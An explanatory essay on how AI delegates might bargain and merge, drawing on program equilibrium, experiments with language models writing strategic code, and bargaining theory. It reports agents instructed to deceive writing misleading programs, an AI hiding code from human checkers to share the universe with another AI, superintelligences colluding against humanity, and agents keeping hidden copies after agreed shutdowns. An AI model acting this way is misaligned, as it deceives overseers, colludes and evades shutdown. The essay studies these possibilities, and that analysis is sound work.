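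Delegates that can read each other's code would also still have to bargain over which outcome to enforce, much as the founders of a joint agent have to bargain over the weights. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the amount the others could hold them down to, which here is 1. Suppose Omar's program cooperates and Ines's cooperates half the time, but each defects if the other player submits a different program. Omar gets 1.5 and Ines gets 4. Omar would prefer 3, but if he alone changes his program he gets 1 at most. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

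### What language models do with each other's code

Until recently, nobody could test these ideas on programs that wrote their own strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can understand strategic code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

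The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but a delegate would need to be wrong far less than 12 per cent of the time before giving up its independence.

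Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play two games against each other. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and get a point for any coin they pick up, but lose two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of their colour. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten matches in each run. Before a match, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, wrote a plan in words, and turned it into Python code. The program could also read the opponent's current code during play.

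The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more than the others did, and only they wrote misleading programs more than rarely. They still did not score much higher than the agents they played against. All three types scored best against cooperative agents, which lost some points to the other two types, but not many.

The researchers calculated how the mix of types would change over time if those with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. This fits the theory, in which transparent programs can support both good and bad outcomes.

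The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other when they rewrote their programs between matches. Another language model judged that only 9.9 per cent of the strategies from the second match on had no link to the opponent's previous program.

In repeated dealings, a record of past behaviour may be enough. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. The models matched and sometimes outperformed the best of these, and they detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds. But a merger happens once, so a founder that later discovers its partner cheated has no next round in which to respond. It therefore has much more reason to check beforehand than the agents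 in these experiments did.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied only two players at a time, gave them perfect access to each other's code, and did not use formal proofs. The models' training data probably also included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), developed independently, also has language models interpret each other's code, and adds a way to improve the programs through written feedback. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the agents exchanged short Python scripts. A script shows what will happen in one match but reveals very little about the neural network that wrote it, which can write a different script for the next match.

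### Building a successor together

An existing AI can show its partners one program and run another. Dai's way round this problem was for the partners to build a new AI together, which they can watch from the start. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario of the next few years of AI development, an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a new superintelligence to carry out a compromise between them, then let it replace them both. A founder could cheat at any of the four stages of this process.

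The founders first have to agree on a design. A founder that expects to grow stronger can drag out the talks, and a weak one can exaggerate its strength to get a larger share. The design could also contain a trap. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines one AI checking another's plans for tiny machines on behalf of humans. The designer hides code in the plans that the checker can see but the humans can't. This code would create a new superintelligence that divides the universe between the two AIs. In a merger, a founder could hide code that favoured only itself, if its partner was worse at checking. People with the cheap delegates Kulveit worries about would be the most exposed.

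Next, they build the joint agent at a site that both monitor. One side might supply sabotaged chips or tampered software, so each founder would have to check the tools as well as the agent. A more basic difficulty is that developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so two founders could watch every step and still not know what goal the agent would pursue. AI 2027 concedes that verifying this goal is impossible today but predicts that it will become easy once researchers can align a superintelligence, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, because whoever can make one follow a company's specification can also make it follow a treaty. Dai's single verification therefore depends on solving one of the main open problems in AI safety.

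The founders would then hand over their resources in stages, because whoever handed over everything first could lose it all. In AI 2027's example, a side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's. It could hide some data centres in advance, but once the new AI ran most of that side's infrastructure, the treaty would require the new AI to hunt them down. The deterrent is weakest at the beginning. A side that cheated at 2 per cent would meet little resistance from its own infrastructure, though it would also have gained little by waiting until then.

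Information is harder to hand over in stages. If the deal collapsed halfway, Ruth could get back control of her house, but her delegate could not take back what it had told the joint agent about her.

Finally, the original agents shut down. If they have agreed to do this at the same moment, each would gain by staying on slightly longer than the other. Software is also easy to copy, so seeing a machine shut down is weak evidence that its agent is gone. The joint agent could carry out the shutdown itself once it controlled the machines. A hidden copy would then have no resources, but it would still know everything the original knew and could wait for a chance to use it.

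For three neighbours, a court or a trusted company could supervise all four stages. The last two blocs would have no such third party. Dai noticed the same problem for minds that rewrite their own goals. Building the new agent together reduces the problem because both blocs can inspect it, but they still have to enforce the transfer and the shutdown themselves.

They could also build the third party. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to AI 2027, the leading American company has two rivals a month behind it. A reader's comment on the piece describes an AI called Consensus-1, whose robotic police force would enforce a treaty and everyone's ownership rights. The AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 would keep building their own factories whenever Consensus-1 or the humans allowed it.

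Delegates might prefer a shared enforcer to a merger, since people could keep their own delegates. But an enforcer strong enough to restrain two blocs that run most of the world might well be a singleton, like a worldwide version of Krier's framework guarantor.

### Whether AIs would coordinate so well

Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to overcome all these difficulties. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people set them against each other. The agents would not need to read each other's code in full, because they could reason about what it probably contains. He describes a designer that commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The deal works if the checker can verify the commitment, and he thinks no human-level mind could verify it. He expects 20 superintelligences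 with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Sceptics reply that such reasoning doesn't apply to today's AIs, because a neural network doesn't contain a utility function that someone could extract and add to another. Anyone who has the network's file can inspect its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but people can inspect brain scans too, and they don't use them to decide whom to trust. In some respects, AIs may find it even harder than people do to trust each other. The police can find a person who breaks a contract, while a program could copy itself to another country. AIs may also differ from one another more than people do, which would make them less predictable to each other.

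Dai replies that an AI would not have to write down its utility function. It might only have to isolate the part of its network that encodes the function, and the founders could then train a joint agent on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some AIs might have goals too entangled with the rest of the network for this, but he expects them to lose out to AIs with separable goals, which can merge and coordinate better. He adds that even agents without utility functions could negotiate and build a successor with compromise values. And since developers can try far more kinds of mind than evolution did, he thinks some will be much better at coordinating than people are, and that competition will favour them.

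The argument from competition has a gap, because an agent does even better if it benefits from others' cooperation without contributing, and competition can favour that too. Dai replies that he means cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual, but whether AIs will have such a mechanism is the point in dispute. His stronger answer is that AIs could build a successor without utility functions. This requires only that AIs become good at making other AIs do what they want, a problem AI developers are already working on for their own purposes.

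If Dai is right about competition, it could work against personal delegates. He expects AIs with simple values to merge more easily, and regards this as bad news. A faithful delegate has complicated values, because it has to represent everything Ruth cares about, including things she has never put into words. Dai also points out that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it works seems unable to merge with one that doesn't, or that does so on different terms. Since Ruth's and Omar's delegates answer to different people, to merge they would have to build a joint agent that both people could correct, or leave Ruth and Omar with less control.

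A view between Yudkowsky's and the sceptics' is that the ability to coordinate will grow gradually, and at different speeds in different AIs. On this view, if people ever hand over much of the running of the world to AIs, they will do so while AIs coordinate only somewhat better than humans. Power would become concentrated gradually, so people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could still pull back. The experiments so far fit this view, since language models can already read and respond to each other's strategies in two-player games, but Anthropic found that they have trouble dealing with lasting peers.

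Gradual growth could still end in a single agent. It gives people time to respond, but they may not agree on whether to do so. People whose delegates had joined a successful bloc early would be benefiting from it, and would have good reason to oppose any limit on its growth.

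## What a joint agent would maximise

Even if founders can watch each other build a joint agent, they still have to decide what it should maximise. Dai assumed that they would choose a weighted average of their utility functions. The best-known argument for this choice is a theorem about societies that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Why founders would accept a weighted sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem with very little mathematics. It has three assumptions:

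1. Each person ranks gambles as an expected-utility agent would.
2. The group does too.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also finds it better, the group ranks it higher.

It follows that the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

To see why, suppose that Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. One coin toss gives both their favourite on heads and both a coconut on tails. Another gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut on tails. Each person has an even chance of their favourite or a coconut in both tosses, so neither has a preference between them, and by the third assumption the group doesn't either. If the group gives two coconuts a value of zero, the first toss is worth half the value of satisfying both people. The second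 is worth half the value of satisfying only Ann plus half the value of satisfying only Bob. The two tosses are worth the same, so the value of satisfying both must be the sum of the two separate values. When only one person's fruit varies, the group has to rank gambles as that person does, so each person's part of the sum is their utility multiplied by a fixed weight.

The third assumption excludes some ideas of fairness. A group that disliked inequality might prefer the first toss, in which Ann and Bob always do equally well, but Harsanyi's group has to be indifferent.

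Founders might also ask why their joint agent should satisfy the second assumption. The online essay *A fungibility theorem* and the paper *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) give an argument that doesn't need it. Each policy, a complete plan for what the joint agent will do in every situation, can be drawn as a point on a graph, with Ruth's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ines's on the vertical axis. The founders can pick between two policies at random, which adds every point on the straight line between them, so the points form a shape with no dents. Its upper right edge is the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal policies. At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point has the highest weighted sum of Ruth's and Ines's expected utilities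 for those weights.

If a policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities, another policy would make one founder better off without hurting the other. If the founders also agree on all the probabilities, the joint agent can add up their weighted utilities first and then maximise the expected total, as Dai proposed.

Real people may not fit even the first assumption. Ruth might be unable to say whether a quieter street is worth a longer drive to work. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) is part of a line of research that extends Harsanyi's approach to people like her. This research gives one person several utility functions and leaves some gambles unranked.

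### Setting the weights

None of this determines the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a policy that maximises one founder's utility and ignores the other's is also Pareto optimal. Ines would never agree to a policy that ignored her utility, because she could do better by staying out.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among possible agreements. For each agreement, the Nash bargaining solution multiplies together the parties' gains over their outside options. The parties then choose the agreement with the highest product.

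Suppose a joint agent would have £100 a week to spend on Ruth and Ines, and each woman's utility is the square root of the amount she gets, because the first few pounds help her most. If the delegates stay separate, fees and disputes use up most of the money, leaving Ruth with £25 and Ines with £4. Their outside options therefore have utilities of 5 and 2.

| Ruth gets | Ines gets | Ruth's utility | Ines's utility | Product of gains |
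|---|---|---|---|---|
| £36 | £64 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| £50 | £50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| £64 | £36 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| £81 | £19 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 9.4 |

The Nash solution gives Ruth £64. To make the joint agent choose this split by itself, the founders set weights in inverse proportion to the gains. Ruth gains 3 and Ines gains 4, so Ruth's weight is four sevenths and Ines's is three sevenths. Doubling all of Ruth's utilities would double the product of gains for every split and leave the ranking of splits the same, so the founders don't need to agree on whose utility scale is right.

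Ruth gets more because she would have more if the talks failed. With equal outside options, they would split the money evenly. Principals with the cheap delegates that worry Kulveit could therefore get a low weight in a merger. That weight would apply to everything the joint agent did, unless a threat to leave could reopen the terms.

Without the square roots, each woman would value every pound equally and the frontier would be a straight line. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that this happens whenever the parties have enough of a shared resource to pay each other for any concession, and that the Nash solution then divides the surplus equally. Merging creates a surplus of £71, so Ruth would get £60.50 and Ines £39.50. It adds that agents could also pay each other in weights, but a weighted sum has trouble producing a particular split when the frontier is straight.

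### One cake or all of them

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both want as much cake as possible and value the hundredth cake as much as the first. If a joint agent gives one of them a higher weight, that one gets every cake. With equal weights, the joint agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so even the tiniest incentive could make it give them all to Alice or all to Bob.

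Defenders of the weighted sum reply that real situations break the tie in a way that benefits both founders in expectation. Suppose the joint agent has £180, and cakes cost £9 each for one founder and £10 each for the other, with each founder equally likely to be the one whose cakes are cheaper. Splitting the money evenly buys ten cakes for one and nine for the other, so each can expect 9.5. Spending it all on the founder whose cakes are cheaper buys 20, so each can expect 10. Founders who care only about the expected number of cakes should prefer this.

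They could also toss a coin before the merger and build an agent that serves only the winner. Ngo objects that a pair that prefers the toss to either result isn't acting as an expected-utility agent, because such an agent can't value a gamble above its best possible outcome. Ngo also argues that the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

Another reply is that few agents have linear tastes. When each extra cake matters less than the one before, the frontier curves and the weighted sum gives a sensible split. With square-root utilities like Ruth's and Ines's, raising one founder's weight from 50 to 51 per cent raises her share from 50 to about 52 per cent, whereas with linear tastes it gives her everything. Founders who aren't sure of their estimates would therefore take a big risk with linear tastes but hardly any with square-root ones. Ngo accepts that the theory has answers when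 the bargaining is ideal, but thinks this sensitivity to the weights shows that something is wrong with it.

### Paperclips and staples

Soon after proposing mergers, Dai described two AIs that might reject a weighted sum. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

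Suppose a joint agent would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and an 88 per cent chance of reaching the staple target. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would get nothing, so if it knew these chances beforehand, it would refuse to merge. If the joint agent gave staples a slightly higher weight, it would always make staples, and the paperclip AI would refuse for the same reason. Dai thought each AI would insist on close to a 50 per cent chance of success.

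A fair coin toss between the two plans would give one founder a 45 per cent chance and the other 44 per cent. But the joint agent would insist on the toss only if it preferred the toss to both plans, which an expected-utility agent can't do. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition might agree to merge only into an AI that isn't, and that the definition may need to be widened.

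One reply is that the founders could hand their power to a trusted mechanism, toss the coin, and only then build an agent that maximises the winner's utility function. That agent would be an ordinary expected-utility agent, because the toss happens before it is built. The founders would have to give up their resources before the toss, since a loser that still held its own could walk away. A third party would therefore have to hold everything both founders own during the toss, and the last two blocs would have no third party to do this.

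The coin could also be weighted. A founder with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war should accept any merger that gives it even a slightly better chance. Dai's figure of roughly 50 per cent makes sense only if the founders are about equally strong.

Few people want 60 per cent of the universe, but many want something that is useless to them unless they get all of it. If even one lorry at night sets off her child's asthma, Ruth gains nothing from halving the number. A joint agent that served both Ruth and a neighbour with the opposite all-or-nothing wish would face Dai's problem on a smaller scale. It might get round the problem by giving each of them their way on different issues, if there were enough issues to trade.

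### Founders who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states that the theorem fails if people use their own subjective probabilities. Critch worked out what founders should do when their probabilities differ.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts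 to a bet on the colour.

A joint agent with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is higher. At exactly one third or two thirds, the agent is indifferent between two of these outcomes, but Critch shows that one of the founders still does worse than under the bet.

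He proved that a Pareto-optimal joint agent must use each founder's own beliefs to judge how well an act serves that founder, and must multiply each founder's weight by the probability that founder gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose two founders start with weights of 0.5 each, and the agent observes something to which one gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which become weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. A second observation with the same probabilities would raise the better predictor's weight to about 0.94.

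The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it updates how much each founder's goals count. Pareto optimality requires the weights to change when the founders' beliefs differ, because keeping them fixed would mean turning down a bet that both founders wanted to make. If the founders have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's formula. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows this approach and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

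The bet is less attractive to anyone who doesn't share both founders' confidence. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, for a total of 30, while an even split gives them 20 each, for a total of 40. At least one of them must therefore be wrong to expect a gain from the bet. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15 from it. Ruth might also be appalled to learn that her delegate had staked her say over the street on a traffic forecast.

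Highly capable delegates might have fewer disagreements to bet on, because they could compare evidence first. Critch assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. A founder who knew that the other had useful evidence might prefer to learn it, and Critch suggests that the founder could give up some weight in return. He also notes that founders may have reasons to misreport what they believe and want.

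Critch and Russell add that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after the bets have settled. This is a serious condition for a coalition, because a delegate that had just lost most of its influence would have less reason to stay. In a merger, the original delegates have shut down and can't object, so a merger could support larger bets than a coalition could. That gives confident founders a reason to merge, but it also means their principals could lose almost all their influence and be unable to leave.

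Founders who differ in patience produce a similar shift. Suppose Omar values a benefit 5 per cent less for every year he has to wait, Ines values it 10 per cent less, and the joint agent starts with equal weights. In the plan it makes at the merger, Omar's utility gets about 63 per cent of the total weight on benefits ten years later. The joint agent has to remember when the merger took place to stick to that plan. If it applied equal weights afresh each year, it would keep revising its plans for later years.

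### Fairness after the merger

In all these cases, once the founders have settled the weights, the joint agent's goal includes nothing about fairness between them. Scott Garrabrant proposes an alternative, geometric rationality, in which the joint agent multiplies the founders' expected utilities instead of adding them. If each founder's utility is measured from its outside option, this is Nash bargaining, except that the joint agent keeps using the rule after the merger.

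Garrabrant's example is a married couple, another Alice and Bob. Alice would like to move to Atlanta, and Bob would like to move to Boston. Bob may also get a wonderful job in California, in which case they will go there. These utilities are invented:

| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 4 |
| Boston | 8 | 3 |
| California | 30 | 3 |

If California is out of the question, the products are 8 for Atlanta and 24 for Boston, so they choose Boston. If there is instead an 80 per cent chance of the job, they have to pick a city in case it falls through. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob's expected utility is 24.4 and Alice's is 3.2, for a product of about 78.1. With Boston, the figures are 25.6 and 3, for a product of 76.8. They now choose Atlanta, because Bob's expected utility is already so high that Alice's gain from Atlanta raises the product more than Bob's gain from Boston would.

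An expected-utility agent couldn't reason like this, because adding the same chance of California to both options must not reverse its preference between the other two cities. Theorists call this condition independence, and Garrabrant rejects it, as others had before him. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's use of it. If only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum can't rank the toss above both outcomes.

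Critics have tried to show that the couple's behaviour would cost them money. Once the job has fallen through, someone could offer them a move to Boston for a penny, and a couple that preferred Boston would pay. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because their plan was fair when they made it, and Bob accepts the outcome because he would have benefited if his luck had been better.

Another criticism is that Alice and Bob could do better by moving to Boston and having Bob compensate Alice in some other way. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximise a sum if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he chose a decision too big for such transfers. Delegates that can make payments cheaply would face such decisions less often than a married couple. But payments can't settle everything, and Krier himself wants equal votes on some matters.

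A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* notes that any single Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum, but a fair procedure may need different weights for different sets of options. In the couple's case, the Nash weight for Bob is about 27 per cent when California is not an option and 12 per cent when it is. Boston beats Atlanta only if his weight is above 14 per cent, so Boston ranks above Atlanta without California and below it with California. No fixed weight gives both rankings. The reply is that the founders could list the sets of options they might face, estimate how likely each one is, and bargain once over a plan for them all, so that one fixed set of weights would be enough.

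The reply is correct if the founders can foresee everything that might come up and agree on how likely each possibility is. Even then, the commenter points out, they would have to find the fair outcome by bargaining and then work out which weights produce it, so the weighted sum would only record that decision. If they can't foresee everything, a procedure that keeps treating them fairly may be worth some loss of efficiency.

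### Merging into a procedure

Ngo takes this further with a theory he calls coalitional agency. He thinks founders who can't foresee every decision should bargain over a decision procedure instead of over outcomes. They would look for one in which each of them does best by following the rules honestly. For instance, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece, so neither has to trust the other or describe their own utility function.

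For larger questions, Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of a decision. A prediction market, in which members buy and sell shares in claims about the future, would combine their beliefs. An auction would decide who controls the next plan, because a plan usually fails if different members control different parts of it. Voting would settle disagreements about values. He favours random ballots, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If Ruth and two neighbours each had one vote, and the neighbours always voted together against her, she would get her way about a third of the time under random ballots and never under majority rule.

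Ngo hypothesises that expected-utility agents bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. He counts Critch's result as partial support, because a prediction market also moves influence towards whoever predicts best. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and nobody has yet proved the hypothesis.

One critic objects that two AIs that merge should want to reach the Pareto frontier, since anywhere else both could do better, and that an agent that maximises a weighted sum would get them there. Ngo answers that the AIs can't always build such an agent. The most consistent way to run a marriage might be to let one spouse decide everything while considering the other's interests, but the other spouse couldn't make sure that this continued. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

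Dai proposes joint construction, but Ngo shares the sceptics' doubts about whether it would work for founding agents whose code contains no explicit utility functions. He suspects that merging is hard mainly because most goals are hard to read. Companies can merge fairly easily because each has something close to a single goal, profit for its shareholders. His other example is the union of Spain through a royal marriage, in which the interests of a whole country were treated as roughly those of its ruling family.

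Dai also expects simple values to merge more easily. Delegates might therefore simplify what their principals want. They might keep income and property values, which are easy to put into a sum, and leave out the character of a street.

Under coalitional agency, Ruth's delegate could instead remain a member of the larger agent and still bid and vote for her. The result would be closer to a bloc with elaborate rules than to the merger Dai had in mind. It would act as one agent towards outsiders, but its members would still bargain with each other, so it would keep some of the transaction costs he hoped to eliminate.

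### Averaging trained models

Developers can already combine models with different objectives. *Rewarded Soups*, a 2023 paper by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, describes training several copies of one pretrained network on different rewards, such as a score for helpful answers or one for short answers, and then averaging the copies' parameters. Developers can shift the average towards any one of the rewards without training a new model for each mixture. The method works only if the copies stay similar enough to be averaged.

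*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to Ngo's question of how one agent can consist of several. It treats agents as probability distributions and studies two ways of pooling them. Suppose one member thinks an event has a 90 per cent chance and another thinks 50 per cent. Linear pooling with equal weights gives the ordinary average, 70 per cent. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives the event a 75 per cent chance. Both methods combine several sets of predictions into one, but the founders of a joint agent also have to agree on who gets what.

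Averaging parameters doesn't settle that either. In a rewarded soup, one developer owns all the copies and chooses the mixture. The copies have no resources to hand over and no outside option, so they can't refuse to take part. Delegates from different suppliers might not have parameters that can be averaged. Averaging parameters can also produce a different model from one trained on the average of the rewards.

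Delegates might still use averaging once they had agreed to merge. If they came from the same base model, it could produce a first version of a joint agent with little compute. They could then test that version on decisions where they had already agreed on the fair outcome.

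## Private information and self-regarding values as obstacles to merging

Founders can set sensible weights only if they know what each of them wants and what each would have without the merger. Ruth's delegate knows this about Ruth, but the other founders have to rely on what it tells them, and it has a reason to exaggerate. In the example of a joint agent with £100 a week to spend, Ines's delegate could have raised her share from £36 to £50 by convincing Ruth's delegate that Ines would do just as well as Ruth outside the merger.

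Even honest delegates might struggle to merge, because each wants its own principal to do well. This value is indexical, meaning it refers to its holder, and it isn't obvious how a single agent could take over several such values.

### Deals lost to secrecy

Suppose Ruth wants to rent Ines's parking space. The space is worth between £0 and £100 a month to each of them, every amount is equally likely, and each delegate knows only its own principal's figure. Both women can gain from a deal whenever the space is worth more to Ruth than to Ines. But Ruth's delegate can get a lower price by understating her figure, and Ines's can get a higher one by overstating hers.

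Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure secures every worthwhile deal when each side knows only its own value. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single object, whose values are independent and can fall anywhere within known, overlapping ranges. If neither party can expect to lose by taking part and no outsider contributes money, any procedure will sometimes leave the object with the person who values it less.

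Cleverer delegates could not escape this by inventing a better procedure. If they did best by bluffing under some set of rules, a mediator could ask for their true figures, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the result. The delegates would then have no reason to lie to the mediator. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which delegates report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure of that kind meets all the conditions.

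Getting both delegates to report honestly requires a subsidy. Ruth's delegate will state her true figure if the price she pays doesn't depend on it, for example if she pays whatever the space is worth to Ines. Ines's delegate will be honest if Ines receives whatever the space is worth to Ruth. If the space is worth £70 to Ruth and £40 to Ines, Ruth pays £40, Ines receives £70, and someone else has to provide the missing £30. This shortfall always equals the whole gain from the deal. It averages £16.67, and no procedure that secures every worthwhile deal works with a smaller average subsidy.

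Without a subsidy, the delegates could name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if Ruth's price is at least as high as Ines's. In equilibrium, Ines's delegate asks for two thirds of what the space is worth to her plus £25, and Ruth's offers two thirds of what it is worth to her plus £8.33. If the space is worth £40 to Ines and £60 to Ruth, the asking price is £51.67 and the offer is £48.33, so they don't trade, although any price between £40 and £60 would have suited both. They trade only when the space is worth at least £25 more to Ruth than to Ines, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure produces larger gains on average in this case.

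| Who controls the deal | Smallest difference that leads to a deal | Chance of a deal | Average gain, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows both figures | £0 | 50% | £16.67 |
| The delegates, with the best procedure | £25 | 28% | £14.06 |
| A broker who maximises profit | £50 | 12.5% | £8.33 |

The chance that Ruth's figure is at least £25 higher is 9/32, and the average difference in those cases is £50. The average gain across all cases is therefore about £14.06 out of a possible £16.67, a loss of about 16 per cent. The deals that fail are mostly small, worth about £12 on average. A broker who controlled the only channel for trade would cause a larger loss, because raising the broker's profit means blocking more deals. Delegates that coordinated through a profit-seeking platform instead of merging could face the same problem.

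The theorem has exceptions. If both sides already know that the space is worth more to Ruth, they can fix a price between the two ranges of possible values. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* collects other results, including that the losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a city-wide market in parking spaces would lose little. Two traders may also be helped by an outside party who can cover a shortfall, when the expected gains are large. The last two blocs in the world would have neither a larger market nor an outside party to cover a shortfall.

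A merger also covers far more than one parking space, and the theory has only begun to deal with larger bargains. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties who negotiate over two assets, and describe even this as a minimal departure from the classic models. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that when the size of each side's gain or loss is private and every size is equally likely, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are, which for delegates means staying separate.

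But private information can also be a reason to merge early. Myerson and Satterthwaite contrast their result with an earlier one by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who found procedures that secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. However, someone who already knows how much a deal is worth to her may expect to lose by taking part, and would refuse if she could. Suppose Ruth and Ines merge before either knows how much she will want a parking space in ten years' time. Both can expect to gain overall, and neither can withdraw if she later finds that her own valuation puts her at a disadvantage. A merger could therefore avoid missed deals, which Dai listed among the costs of trading, when they concern wishes that nobody has yet formed. Anything the founders already know and hide is still an obstacle to the merger itself.

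### When the alternative is a fight

If Ruth and Ines fail to agree, Ruth parks somewhere else, but two blocs that fail to agree on a merger might fight. Each bloc's claim about what it would get without a deal is then a claim about who would win. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both would save money and lives by agreeing on the likely result in advance.

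Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each side at least $30. But if both are certain they would win, each wants at least $80, and no division can satisfy them.

Fearon thought ignorance alone could not explain such a disagreement, because the states could share what they know and reach the same estimate. One obstacle to sharing is that each side gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so the other side can't trust what it says. If a government conceded more whenever its rival threatened to fight, the rival would always make the threat, and the government would learn nothing from it.

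Revealing private information can also destroy the advantage it gives. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this, but explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to succeed.

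Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't commit to keeping a peaceful agreement. If whichever state attacks first wins three times out of four, attacking first is worth $55 to either state after the cost of the war. No peaceful division can give both of them $55, so at least one will always be tempted to attack, even if they agree about each other's strength. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages this large explain many wars by themselves, but smaller ones still reduce the number of divisions that both sides would honour.

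A completed merger solves this problem because it leaves no separate forces to attack with. During the handover, though, one side might still attack if it could gain enough by doing so before the merger is finished. Very capable AIs would probably be better than generals at predicting the outcome of a war from a given set of facts, but that helps with private information only if they can safely show it to each other.

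### Letting the other side look

Delegates might do this by opening themselves to inspection. In simple cases, delegates that can prove their private information will end up revealing all of it. The delegate with the best outside option proves it to get better terms. Everyone then assumes that the silent delegates have worse options, so the delegate with the next best option proves its own too. This continues until staying silent shows that a delegate has the worst outside option. Economists call this unravelling.

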